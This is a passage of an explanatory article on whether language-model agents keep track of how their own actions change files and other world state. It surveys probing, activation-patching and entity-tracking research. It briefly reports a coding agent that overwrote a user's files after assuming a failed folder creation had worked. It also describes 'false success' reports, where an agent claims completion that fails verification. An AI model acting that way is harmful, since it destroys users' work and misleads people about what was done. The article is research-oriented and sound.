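# Do language model agents keep track of how their own actions change the world?

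## What it means to keep track of a changing world

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result as text, and chooses again. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. Coding assistants, for example, open files, change them, run tests, and tell the user what they did. Each change alters the material the agent is working on, so a file path that was right at the start of a job may be wrong twenty steps later because of something the agent did. An agent can cope with this by tracking its changes, by looking again before each action, or by luck, and someone who sees only the finished job cannot tell which.

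### How a transformer produces text

The language model in most such agents is a transformer, a type of neural network. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software converts to integers. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of layer k as two additions:

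h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ₋₁ stands for the numbers that enter the layer, and the MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, the layer computes a query, compares it with a key at each position it can access, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds in the weighted average of what those positions hold. McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, illustrate this with the sentence "John hit the ball with the bat". The query from "bat" closely matches the key for "hit", and the information this brings in is enough to establish that the bat is not an animal.

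All these intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The model uses the activations at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

In a model that writes from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later text never changes the activations at an earlier token. If line 3 of a document puts a file in one folder and line 40 moves it to another, the activations at line 3 still fit the old location, and only positions from line 40 onwards can carry the new one. Because a transformer can't overwrite the old value, updating has to mean that later positions carry the new value and that the positions after them draw on it instead of the old one.

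### What the loop adds

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model responds with a message. Codex sends the whole conversation with each query, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

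The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout the run. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) builds this into its formal definition of an agent's episode, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as the critical difference between a run and training. So the model's only information about its own past actions comes from the record, which consists of the task, the actions so far, the results, and any reasoning the harness has kept. At step 14, for example, its only memory of the command it issued at step 4 is the command's text, if that text is still in the record. Providers cache computations from earlier requests to save work, but the cache adds no information because the same text would produce the same computations again.

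A little notation helps to keep the record apart from the world. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, describe an environment that takes an action and gives back an observation while its own state changes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) writes the record as a transcript to which the harness appends each action and its result. With the symbols brought into line:

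(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | sₜ, aₜ)

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The world state s is the actual state of the environment at a given step, a is the action, o is the observation (the text that comes back), and r is the record. The sign ~ allows for chance in the outcome, and ⊕ means "append". The model receives r but never s itself, so it sees only the parts of s that the observations show.

An action can change s a great deal without returning any useful information. Long and colleagues give the example of deleting a file called report.txt. The command may print nothing, but a later attempt to read the file should fail. Rereading earlier observations may not reveal this, so the agent has to infer the change from the action and either remember it or infer it again when it matters.

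### A moved file

Suppose an agent is tidying a software project. At step 4 it runs the command `mv app/settings.yaml config`, which moves a settings file from the folder `app` to the folder `config`. The tool returns an empty line, which is normal when this command succeeds. Ten steps later, after other work, the agent must edit the settings file. The command at step 4 implies the file's new path, but no observation has given it, and every mention of the file before step 4 has the old path.

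There is a further catch. If the project has no folder named `config`, the same command renames the file to `config`, and again prints nothing. Two different world states produce the same observation. The standard formal treatment, which the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, sets out for agents in general, gives the agent a belief b, a probability for each state the world might be in. The agent then revises b after every action:

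bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ O(oₜ₊₁ | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s)

The sum adjusts the old belief for the effects of the action, and the factor O gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. Suppose the odds were nine to one that the folder existed. After the move, the odds are nine to one that the file is inside `config`, and the empty line doesn't change these odds because it fits both cases equally well. Listing the project's contents would show where the file went. This is how an ideal agent would update its beliefs, and a language model may not do anything like it.

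Real agents have failed in much this way. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's coding agent tried to create a folder, failed, and continued as if the folder existed. It then moved the files, overwriting all but one of them.

Harness designers try to give agents feedback even when a command prints nothing. In *SWE-agent*, an early coding agent (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), the interface inserted a sentence in such cases: "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output". This is a kind of receipt, the part of the record that bears on whether an action took effect. It does not give the file's location, and in this example it would be the same whether or not `config` was a folder.

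Agent systems also shorten their records. SWE-agent reduced every observation older than the last five to a single line. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 18.0% of 300 programming tasks this way, against 15.0% with the full history. Current systems do similar things. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context editing* describes clearing old tool results and earlier reasoning from the history, and both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can replace a long conversation with a condensed version. Anthropic's engineers warn that condensing too much can drop details whose importance shows only later. The move at step 4 is such a detail. If it is dropped, the agent can't infer the new path from the record and has to look for it.

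### Four claims in one

Now suppose that at step 14 the agent edits `config/settings.yaml` and tells the user so. It is natural to say that it kept track of the file. That sentence runs together four claims:

- The state is represented: one can read the file's new location from the model's activations.
- It is updated: the activations came to carry the new location when the move happened.
- It is used: that representation guides the edit command.
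- It is reported correctly: what the agent tells the user matches the world state.

The activations can represent the file's location at step 14 even if the model didn't update anything at step 4. The model may attend back to the move command when it has to make the edit, and work out the path then. This is reconstruction on demand, whereas a running update revises a stored state each time an event changes it. Since both produce activations that represent the correct folder at step 14, a researcher has to examine the steps in between, before the model needs the location, to tell them apart.

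A model can also update its information about the world and then fail to use it. If the record contains `app/settings.yaml` thirty times and never the new path, the model may copy the old path into its edit command even though its activations encode the right folder. Conversely, a correct edit is not evidence of tracking if the agent searched the project for the file first. Searching is good practice, but the agent then gets the path from a new observation.

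An agent's report on its changes is a piece of text generated separately from the changes themselves. Bolin notes that a Codex turn always ends with a message to the user, although the main output is often the changed code. The agent may edit the right file but name a different one in its report. It may also give the right location merely by repeating the user's original request ("put the settings in `config`") as though it were a result.

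An agent can summarize its record accurately and still be wrong about the world if a call returned a success code without doing what the agent asked. *RECEIPT* (2026), a study of agents that operate web services, calls this a false return. It distinguishes what a process does, what the harness records and what the agent reports, and it defines a false success as a claim of completion that fails the task's verification.

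### What probes and interventions can show

Evidence on the first claim comes mostly from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on activations. For the moved file, they would collect many transcripts in which files change folders, take the activations h at a chosen layer and token, and fit weights W and b so that Wh + b identifies the right folder. If the probe also identifies the right folder in transcripts that weren't used to train it, the activations contain information about the file's location.

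A model's activations may contain the file's location only indirectly. If the last folder mentioned in each transcript is also where the file ended up, a probe that detects the last folder mentioned will score perfectly. A powerful probe may also compute the location itself, or fit noise. Barez and colleagues describe a check called the control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If the difference is small, the high score is weak evidence about the model.

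Even a clean, selective probe does not show whether later layers use the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this by breaking a model's activations into features, then ranking them by how heavily a probe relied on them and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the features the probe relied on did not drive the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a mismatch in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the positions that showed objects, yet those positions had no influence on the output. In the middle layers, the count was only weakly readable from positions that did influence the output, so a failed probe does not prove that the information is missing.

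Part of the problem is how researchers fit the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted with ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit a linear map, decode a quantity well, but the directions they find fail when researchers use them to change the model's behaviour. In a toy transformer, this happened even with exhaustive data. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave directions close to those from a method that searches for them by intervening on the model.

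Intervening is the more direct test of use. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction w,

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

and see whether behaviour gets worse. In activation patching they transplant it. They would take the location component from a run in which the file went to `config`, insert it at the same point in a run in which the file went to `archive`, and see whether the edit command now names `config`. If it does, the model uses what the probe reads. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, works on the same principle.

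These methods also have weaknesses, as Barez and colleagues point out. Removing information may leave traces of it or damage something else, and a steering vector can produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Unchanged behaviour is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold the information in more than one place. This last problem is acute for an agent because the move command is still in the record, so a model that has lost the location at one position can recover it by attending to the command again.

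### Tests from human readers

Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in people who read stories. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) defines a situation model as a mental model of entities, the relations between them, and the sequence of states they have been in. McClelland and colleagues describe a classic experiment that shows how this differs from memory for wording. People heard that two frogs rested beside a floating log and a fish swam under it. They rejected a later version that replaced "it" with "them", because a fish under the frogs is a different scene. When the frogs had rested on the log, the same change did not alter the scene, and people accepted the new sentence as the one they had heard.

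This work supplies tests that can also be used on agents. They check whether two histories that end in the same state lead to the same behaviour, whether a change requires extra processing when it happens, whether the end of one event alters what stays available, and whether a contradiction has a detectable effect. Correctness should be judged against the actual state of the world rather than human performance. McClelland and colleagues stress that a person's understanding of a situation may be incomplete or inaccurate, and a reader who is mistaken about the location of the settings file is as wrong as an agent that makes the same mistake. A transformer can attend to its whole context, while a reader cannot consult every earlier word at once, so a model may get the state right without showing the extra processing seen in people. Models can also make errors that people rarely make. Mahowald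 and colleagues mention language models that would write "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." A test built only around human mistakes would miss this kind of error.

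## Whether the current state can be read from a model's activations

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) claims that language models encode the situation a text describes and revise the encoding as the text goes on. In an example like the paper's, a player takes a key, the only item, out of a chest. The text never mentions that the chest is now empty, but a sensible continuation can't have the player take an apple out of it. The idea comes from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats each new sentence as a change to the set of situations compatible with the text so far. If training on text produces something similar in a language model, a simple probe should be able to read unstated facts from the model's activations.

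### Beakers and text adventures

Li and colleagues tested BART and T5, two small models of the time, on two kinds of text. In Alchemy, each text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives human-written instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The text doesn't list the contents again, but a reader can work them out after each instruction. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up. Some facts about a game stay unknown until the player discovers them, so the probe classified statements such as "the key is in the chest" as true, false or unknown. The researchers trained each model further on these texts, froze its weights, and then fitted the probe.

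For beaker k, the probe took the average activations hₖ at the words that describe the beaker in the opening, and picked the amount v and colour c that matched them best:

(v̂, ĉ) = argmax over v, c of eₖ(v, c) · (W hₖ + u)

Here eₖ(v, c) is the model's own encoding of a sentence that gives beaker k those contents, and W and u are the fitted weights. A beaker's final contents can be read from the activations at the words that give its initial contents because BART and T5 use an encoder in which each word can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. A pour in the last sentence can therefore alter the activations in the first. This can't work in the left-to-right models described earlier, where the new state can appear only at later positions.

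The table gives the percentage of cases the probe got right for single items (a beaker, a game object or a pair of objects) and for complete states, where every item had to be right.

| | Alchemy, items | Alchemy, complete states | TextWorld, items | TextWorld, complete states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
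| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Most of the advantage over an untrained network came from the models' original training on general text. The probe correctly read the state of 74.1% of beakers from T5 without further training on Alchemy, compared with 62.8% from the best network trained only on Alchemy. Where the probe read from mattered more in Alchemy than in TextWorld. In Alchemy, it did best at the words describing the beaker in question, especially the colour word, and did barely better than guessing the most common state when it read from another beaker's description. In TextWorld, it lost only one to three points when it read facts about one object from mentions of a different object.

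Li and colleagues then edited the activations to see whether the models used this information. They wrote two texts with the same opening, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They ran the model on both texts, then took the activations for the first and replaced those at the second beaker's description with the corresponding activations from the other run. If the activations carry the state, this mixture, which no real text had produced, should represent both beakers as empty, and the model should not pour from either. With the edit, 75.4% of the instructions T5 generated made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7% with the edit, compared with 20.4% and 16.1% without it.

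### Where the accuracy came from

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed the Alchemy results to see which beakers the probe had got right. An instruction involves at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers in the test were still as the opening description had them. Another 24.9% had started with liquid in them and ended up empty. For these, an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" is enough to determine the answer, whatever the beaker held before. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the opening description with the instructions. The probe was right on 3.1% of those and 86.8% of all the others.

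Li and colleagues had published their own breakdown of the probe's errors in an appendix, and it looks much better for the model. The BART probe was wrong on 13.3% of unchanged beakers and 44.6% of changed ones. The two analyses are compatible, because about two thirds of the changed beakers had ended up empty. The appendix also shows that whenever the probe was wrong about a beaker, its answer was either the initial contents or "empty". This supports Kim and Schuster, because a probe that could detect only whether some instruction had touched the beaker would make the same kind of mistake.

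The linear probe may have been too weak. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the contents from the same activations, it got all seven beakers right in 53.5% of cases, compared with none for an untrained network. But a decoder is itself a large network, and like any powerful probe, it could have learned to work out the results of the pours itself.

Kim and Schuster also objected to the other two experiments. Many TextWorld facts never vary (the chest of drawers is in the bedroom in every game), and a guesser that ignores the game and gives the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5%. The probe's 96.9% removes nearly three quarters of that guesser's errors, so these regularities don't explain all of its accuracy, although the figure mixes facts that the player changed with facts that stayed as described. In the editing test, the transplanted description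 always came from a text in which that beaker was drained, so the edit may have carried over little more than the effect of the word "drain". Ruling this out would require operations that don't reveal the final state.

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, had already raised the related worry that the probe may have learned regularities of the datasets that had little to do with tracking, because Li and colleagues fitted it on examples that closely resembled the test examples. The objections mostly hold. The 2021 experiments show that general training makes these texts easier to decode, but they are weak evidence that the models combined a starting state with a series of changes.

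### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster designed a replacement task that blocks the shortcuts. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, drawn from a hundred ordinary nouns, and then describes up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence of the form "Box 2 contains", and an answer counts only if it names every object in the box and no others. No operation empties a box regardless of what was in it, and an object's name can't be used to guess where it will end up. Kim and Schuster also reported accuracy by the number of operations that had affected the box, so that a model couldn't get a high average from boxes that no operation had affected. For comparison, they used a baseline that guesses up to three objects from those mentioned in the same clauses as the box.

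Most of the 2023 models failed, with Flan-T5 and GPT-3 largely repeating the initial contents. Only a version of GPT-3.5 beat the guesser consistently, and after seven operations on a box it still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. Its accuracy dropped slightly when the worked examples in the prompt used different wording from the test. It had more trouble with operations such as "move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which depend on the current state because they don't name the objects. As these accumulated, its accuracy fell quickly towards the guesser's level. GPT-4 did considerably better on all versions of the task, but it also got worse with more operations.

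This task measures only a model's answers. But a model computes its answers from its activations, so if it is reliably right after several changes, its activations must contain the state by the time it answers. The task can't show whether they contained it earlier. It may also demand more than ordinary tracking. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) points out that people would need time and probably pen and paper to do the task, and finds that a model with 410 million parameters tracks entities in ordinary stories at a human level.

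All the GPT-3.5 models beat the GPT-3 models, including one GPT-3.5 model with no training on human feedback. The two families differed in several ways, and one difference was that all the GPT-3.5 models had trained on a large amount of computer code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested whether code was the reason by comparing open models with versions that their developers had trained further on code. The code versions of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model were clearly better whenever at least one operation had affected the box. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Gemma. Extra training on mathematics helped little. The 34-billion-parameter Llemma, for example, which is Code Llama trained further on mathematics, scored 47.9%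 on changed boxes, against Code Llama's 45.5%.

Kim and colleagues suggest that code gives a stronger training signal because writing a correct program requires keeping track of what each variable holds. That is plausible, but the study doesn't fully separate the effect of code from the effect of more training. The code models had also seen far more text in total (500 billion extra tokens for Code Llama), and no model in the study received the same amount of additional ordinary prose. The weak results for mathematics suggest that extra training alone isn't enough, although the mathematical datasets were smaller, some by a factor of a hundred or more.

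### What newer models do

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested models from 2024 and earlier on several short tasks, so the scores are now out of date. In one task, three people stand in a line and pairs of them swap places. The model must then say whether one person is to the left or right of another. After one swap, GPT-3.5 scored near the 50% expected from guessing, and the open model Mixtral did so after two. GPT-4o scored between 96% and 100% through ten swaps without writing out any steps. Llama 3 70B was close to chance after two swaps when it answered directly, but scored 72% to 90% through ten swaps when it wrote out its reasoning.

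Reasoning makes a similar difference in models from 2026. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) told models which object was at which location, described a series of swaps, and asked where the objects were. When Gemma-4-26b had to answer at once, it located a moved object every time after one swap and roughly 90% of the time after two, but only 40% to 75% of the time after three or four. It could still repeat the last swap correctly every time, so its failure was in combining the swaps. Dai and Fan also tested 13 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, 12 of them could handle more swaps, typically more than four times as many. An agent that reasons before it acts is therefore much less likely to lose track after three changes than these immediate answers suggest.

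The same study includes an editing experiment that avoids the problem with the word "drain". Dai and Fan wrote pairs of histories with two swaps each. The first swap differed between the two histories, so the objects ended up in different places, but the sentence describing the second swap was identical. They ran Gemma on one history and replaced its activations over the shared sentence, from the eighth layer upwards, with those from the other history. The full original history stayed in the context. Because the shared sentence had the same words in both histories, any shift in the answers had to come from information about earlier events in the transplanted activations.

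After the edit, the model gave the location from the other history in 28% to 59% of cases for objects whose location differed between the two histories, depending on the number of objects and the type of change. The figure was 13% to 39% when Dai and Fan wrote the original activations back in as a control. The edit produced more such answers than its control in every condition, by 8 to 40 percentage points. The model still identified the original first swap correctly in all 48 histories of every condition, so the edit had changed the locations the model gave without changing its account of the text. In an earlier version of the experiment, the histories differed in the last swap itself. That edit changed the location the model gave for every object, but the model also misreported the last swap. Dai and Fan discarded this design because it replaced information about the text rather than about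 the state.

This is better evidence than the beaker experiments provided, but it comes from one model and fairly short histories. It also doesn't show how much the state matters once a model is allowed to reason. When Dai and Fan turned reasoning on, Gemma applied the swaps in order from the written history and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 cases despite the edit. It is also disputed whether models build up the state step by step. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) finds that they instead gather the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear.

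### Othello boards

The clearest positive results come from board games, where the rules are exact and the researcher knows the complete state after every move. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each placement flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a square can change colour many times in a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

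Small nonlinear probes could read the contents of each square from this model's activations with an error of about 2%, compared with about 20% for linear probes. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe read a disc as flipped, the model switched to predicting moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, which the model could not have memorised. So the activations held the current state of the board, and the model used it to predict moves.

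The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to predict whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes trained on those labels worked very well. Probes of an agent could fail for the same reason, for instance if the model encoded a file's location relative to the current folder and the probe was trained to predict the full path.

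As Kim and Schuster point out, a result about Othello moves does not show whether a model tracks changes described in ordinary language. The Othello model was trained on a single task, and nearly everything about the board was relevant to that task. A general language model learns from text in which most state changes have no effect on the next word.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A model can predict well without a consistent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn when given a start, a destination and the turns so far. Probes could also read the current intersection from the activations with high accuracy. Both results would usually count as evidence that the models tracked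 their location.

The researchers then applied a stricter test, based on the theory of finite automata. Let C(x) be the set of continuations the model accepts after a history x. If the model has a coherent map, two things should hold:

- If histories x and y end at the same intersection, with the same destination, then C(x) = C(y).
- If they end at different intersections, C(x) and C(y) should differ in the way the real streets require.

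The models often failed, particularly when they were trained on efficient routes rather than random walks. They would accept a continuation after one route to an intersection but reject it after another route to the same place. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' outputs, it contained streets that don't exist and connections that would have to pass over other roads. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers forced the models to take detours.

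A model can pass the easier tests and fail this one because choosing a single legal turn requires very little knowledge of the map. Many intersections permit the same turns, so a model that confuses them will rarely make an illegal move on a normal trip. The same issue arises in a file system, where an agent can move a file with one command, or copy it to the new folder and delete the original. Both histories leave the file in the same place with the same contents, so the agent should treat it the same way afterward. A probe that reads the right folder after either history would not show that the agent does so.

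Vafa and colleagues returned to the question in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), this time by training models further on a small amount of data from a related task and looking at how they generalised. A transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately did not learn Newton's law of gravitation when they trained it further to predict forces. The law it appeared to follow changed with the sample of data. They also trained Othello models to output the board, and many of the boards were wrong but allowed the same next moves as the right one. These models had apparently learned to group positions by their legal next moves.

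This doesn't refute the earlier Othello result. A probe trained on many examples can find information that is present in some form, while giving a model only a few examples to learn from shows which distinctions it uses most easily. The second measure may matter more for an agent, because after an unexpected error, as after a detour, it needs parts of the state that didn't affect its earlier commands.

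### Things that a conversation never introduced

In conversation, a model has to track which things exist before it can track where they are. Linguists use the term "discourse entities" for things that a text introduces and can refer to later. "Arthur owns a dog" introduces a dog, but "Arthur doesn't own a dog" does not. Schuster and Linzen tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 handle this difference correctly, using four contrasts: plain versus negated statements, having something versus wanting it, knowing versus doubting, and managing to do something versus failing to.

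When the context contained one noun, the models mostly gave a follow-up about that thing a higher relative probability if the context had introduced it. But a model could do this by learning that certain kinds of follow-up tend to come after negative sentences. Schuster and Linzen therefore wrote contexts with two nouns, such as a sentence in which someone owns a dog but not a cat, and compared "the dog" with "the cat" as the subject of the next sentence. They also swapped the nouns and the order of the clauses. People got nearly all of these right, but the models were much less reliable. In more than half of the cases, the smallest GPT-2 preferred the same follow-up whichever of the two things existed. When the models freely continued such contexts, 22% of GPT-2 XL's referring expressions and 21% of GPT-3's referred to something the context had not introduced.

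Those percentages come from models that nobody now uses for agents, but the contrast between managing and failing to do something is still a useful test because tool results often report one or the other. The agent in Gupta's report made a similar mistake with a command rather than a sentence when it carried on after failing to create a folder, although an incident report can't show whether the cause was the same.

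### Probes that change their meaning during a conversation

All the probes so far assume that a direction in the activations means the same thing throughout a text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this assumption on Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions, supplied each question with both answers in turn, and took the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". On generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, they fitted a linear probe φ to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. They summarised how well it did on a set of questions with a margin:

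M = Σ [ φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer) ]

The margin is positive when the probe ranks the answers correctly and negative when it ranks them the wrong way round.

The margin turned negative after a brief exchange in which the user declares that today is "opposite day". The probe might only have learned to detect which answer the model was about to give, so Lampinen and colleagues refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training set. It then had to detect the factual answer whether or not the model was supposed to reverse it. They then replayed two longer conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and one in which it endorses chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

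The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative, so the probe now classified the activations for factual answers as non-factual. The model's answers changed in the same direction. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and very small in the 4-billion-parameter one.

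Two further results suggest that the effect comes from the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. It moved much less when the context contained a story that was plainly science fiction. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model believes. They tested only a few conversations, and because they read the activations after an answer was in place, they couldn't verify that these activations cause the model's answers.

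A good encoding of world state should change when, and only when, an event changes the world. In these conversations, the probe's reading reversed because of how the conversation had gone, although nothing in the world had changed. In some cases, steering the model along a direction also had opposite effects on its behaviour at different points in the same conversation. A probe that reads which folder a settings file is in could fail in a similar way. A researcher who fitted it on short transcripts would have to test it again late in long runs, both at steps where the agent moved the file and at steps where it only discussed moving it.

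## Updating as events happen or working the state out when asked

A model that names the right folder after a file has moved twice may have revised a stored location at each move (a running update) or worked the location out from the text when it needed it (reconstruction on demand). Let s₀ be the starting state, aₜ the t-th change and sₜ the state after it. A running update computes each state from the one before:

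sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Reconstruction waits for a question q and computes only the answer:

answer = g(q, s₀, a₁, …, aₜ)

If the model updates the state as events happen, a probe should be able to read the whole current state after every change, including the locations of objects that nobody has asked about. If the model works the state out when asked, the probe should find little beyond the latest change until the question arrives, and after that only the part of the state that the question concerns. Editing the activations for a sentence halfway through should alter every later state if the model keeps a running update, but only that sentence's contribution to the answer if the model works the state out when asked.

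### How a model ties a thing to its place

Either method needs some way to record which object goes with which place. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. Something in the activations has to connect France with Alice rather than Bob. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that LLaMA 30B gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the activations of both members:

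activations at the person = f(person) + b(k)

activations at the country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is the number of the pair, and b(k) and c(k) are two vectors that stand for the same tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by switching the tags. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many texts, which cancelled out the particular names and countries. They then added this difference to the first country and subtracted it from the second. As expected, the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy on the two questions fell from 99% and 100% to 0% and 3%. Switching the tags on the people instead had the same effect. When they switched both, the pairs matched again and accuracy rose to 97% and 99%. Using random vectors instead of the tag differences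 changed almost nothing.

The tags seem to encode order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui studied descriptions of boxes and their contents and found a small subspace of the activations that mainly encodes the order in which the pairs appeared (*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, 2024).

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model looks these tags up, mainly by studying Llama-3-70B. Their stories had two characters. In one example, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. At the word for each drink, the model stores the drink's order number together with the order numbers of the character and the container, which serve as an address. When the model is asked about Carla's container, it builds a copy of the matching order numbers at the last token. Attention uses this copy as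 a pointer to find the address and retrieve "second drink". A further lookup turns "second drink" into "coffee".

The evidence for the two stages comes from an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They wrote another story with the characters and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. They then copied the activations at the last token from this story into the run on the original one. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the drink itself had already reached the last token. When they copied them at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is the right answer to neither story. This would make sense if the activations at that stage held only "first drink", and the model then looked up the first drink in the original text. The effect was consistent across 80 cases.

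The model leaves the information about the drink where the text mentions it and retrieves it late. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this because they process a text without access to what comes next, so labeling information for later retrieval is more useful than resolving every question in advance. This is close to working the state out when asked. But each container in these stories is filled only once. If Carla later poured out the coffee, the label at "coffee" would still be there, and the model would need a way to discount it.

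### One box or all of them

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Zilu Tang and colleagues studied how models track objects as their locations change. They used a slightly reworded version of Kim and Schuster's boxes task, in which each operation puts, removes or moves objects and the model has to complete a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". Most experiments used CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Llama-3.1-70B and the small Gemma-2-2B.

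The researchers fitted three sets of probes to the activations at the final "the". The first set predicted the state of the whole world, meaning which of the seven boxes, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. For objects that the text had mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second set predicted only whether each object was in the queried box, and its accuracy was close to 90%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The third set predicted only whether the text had mentioned each object, and it also did well. The final token therefore carries information about which objects exist and which are in the queried box, but very little about where the others are.

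The 90% figure overstates the probe's accuracy, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes and "no" is usually the right answer. According to an appendix, the probe found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box, and 57% of the objects it placed there belonged there. Tang and colleagues could read the contents much less accurately earlier in the text. A similar probe at the box number in each operation, where a running update should have stored that box's new contents, found 29% of the objects, and only 13% of its positive answers were right. For the 70B model, the figures were 51% and 15%.

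This fits reconstruction much better than a running update, but I would not call it conclusive. The probes at the operations used only the model's last layer, where activations mostly serve to predict the next word, so they could have missed a state held in the middle layers. The models also did poorly on the task in this format, which gave them no instructions or worked examples, so they couldn't be expected to have a good running record of the boxes. CodeLlama named the exact contents of non-empty boxes in 2% to 29% of cases, depending on the number of operations, and Llama-3.1-70B did so for all boxes in 26% to 56% of cases.

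The model could also make a running update across layers rather than across the text, applying the first change in one layer at the final token, the second in a later layer, and so on. To check this, Tang and colleagues fitted probes for the earlier contents of the queried box, using only examples that the model had answered correctly. If the model applied the changes in order, the oldest contents should be easiest to read in the earliest layers. Instead, the probes read the old contents at around the same layers as the current ones, though less accurately. The model therefore appears to collect the relevant operations all at once.

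### How a put works

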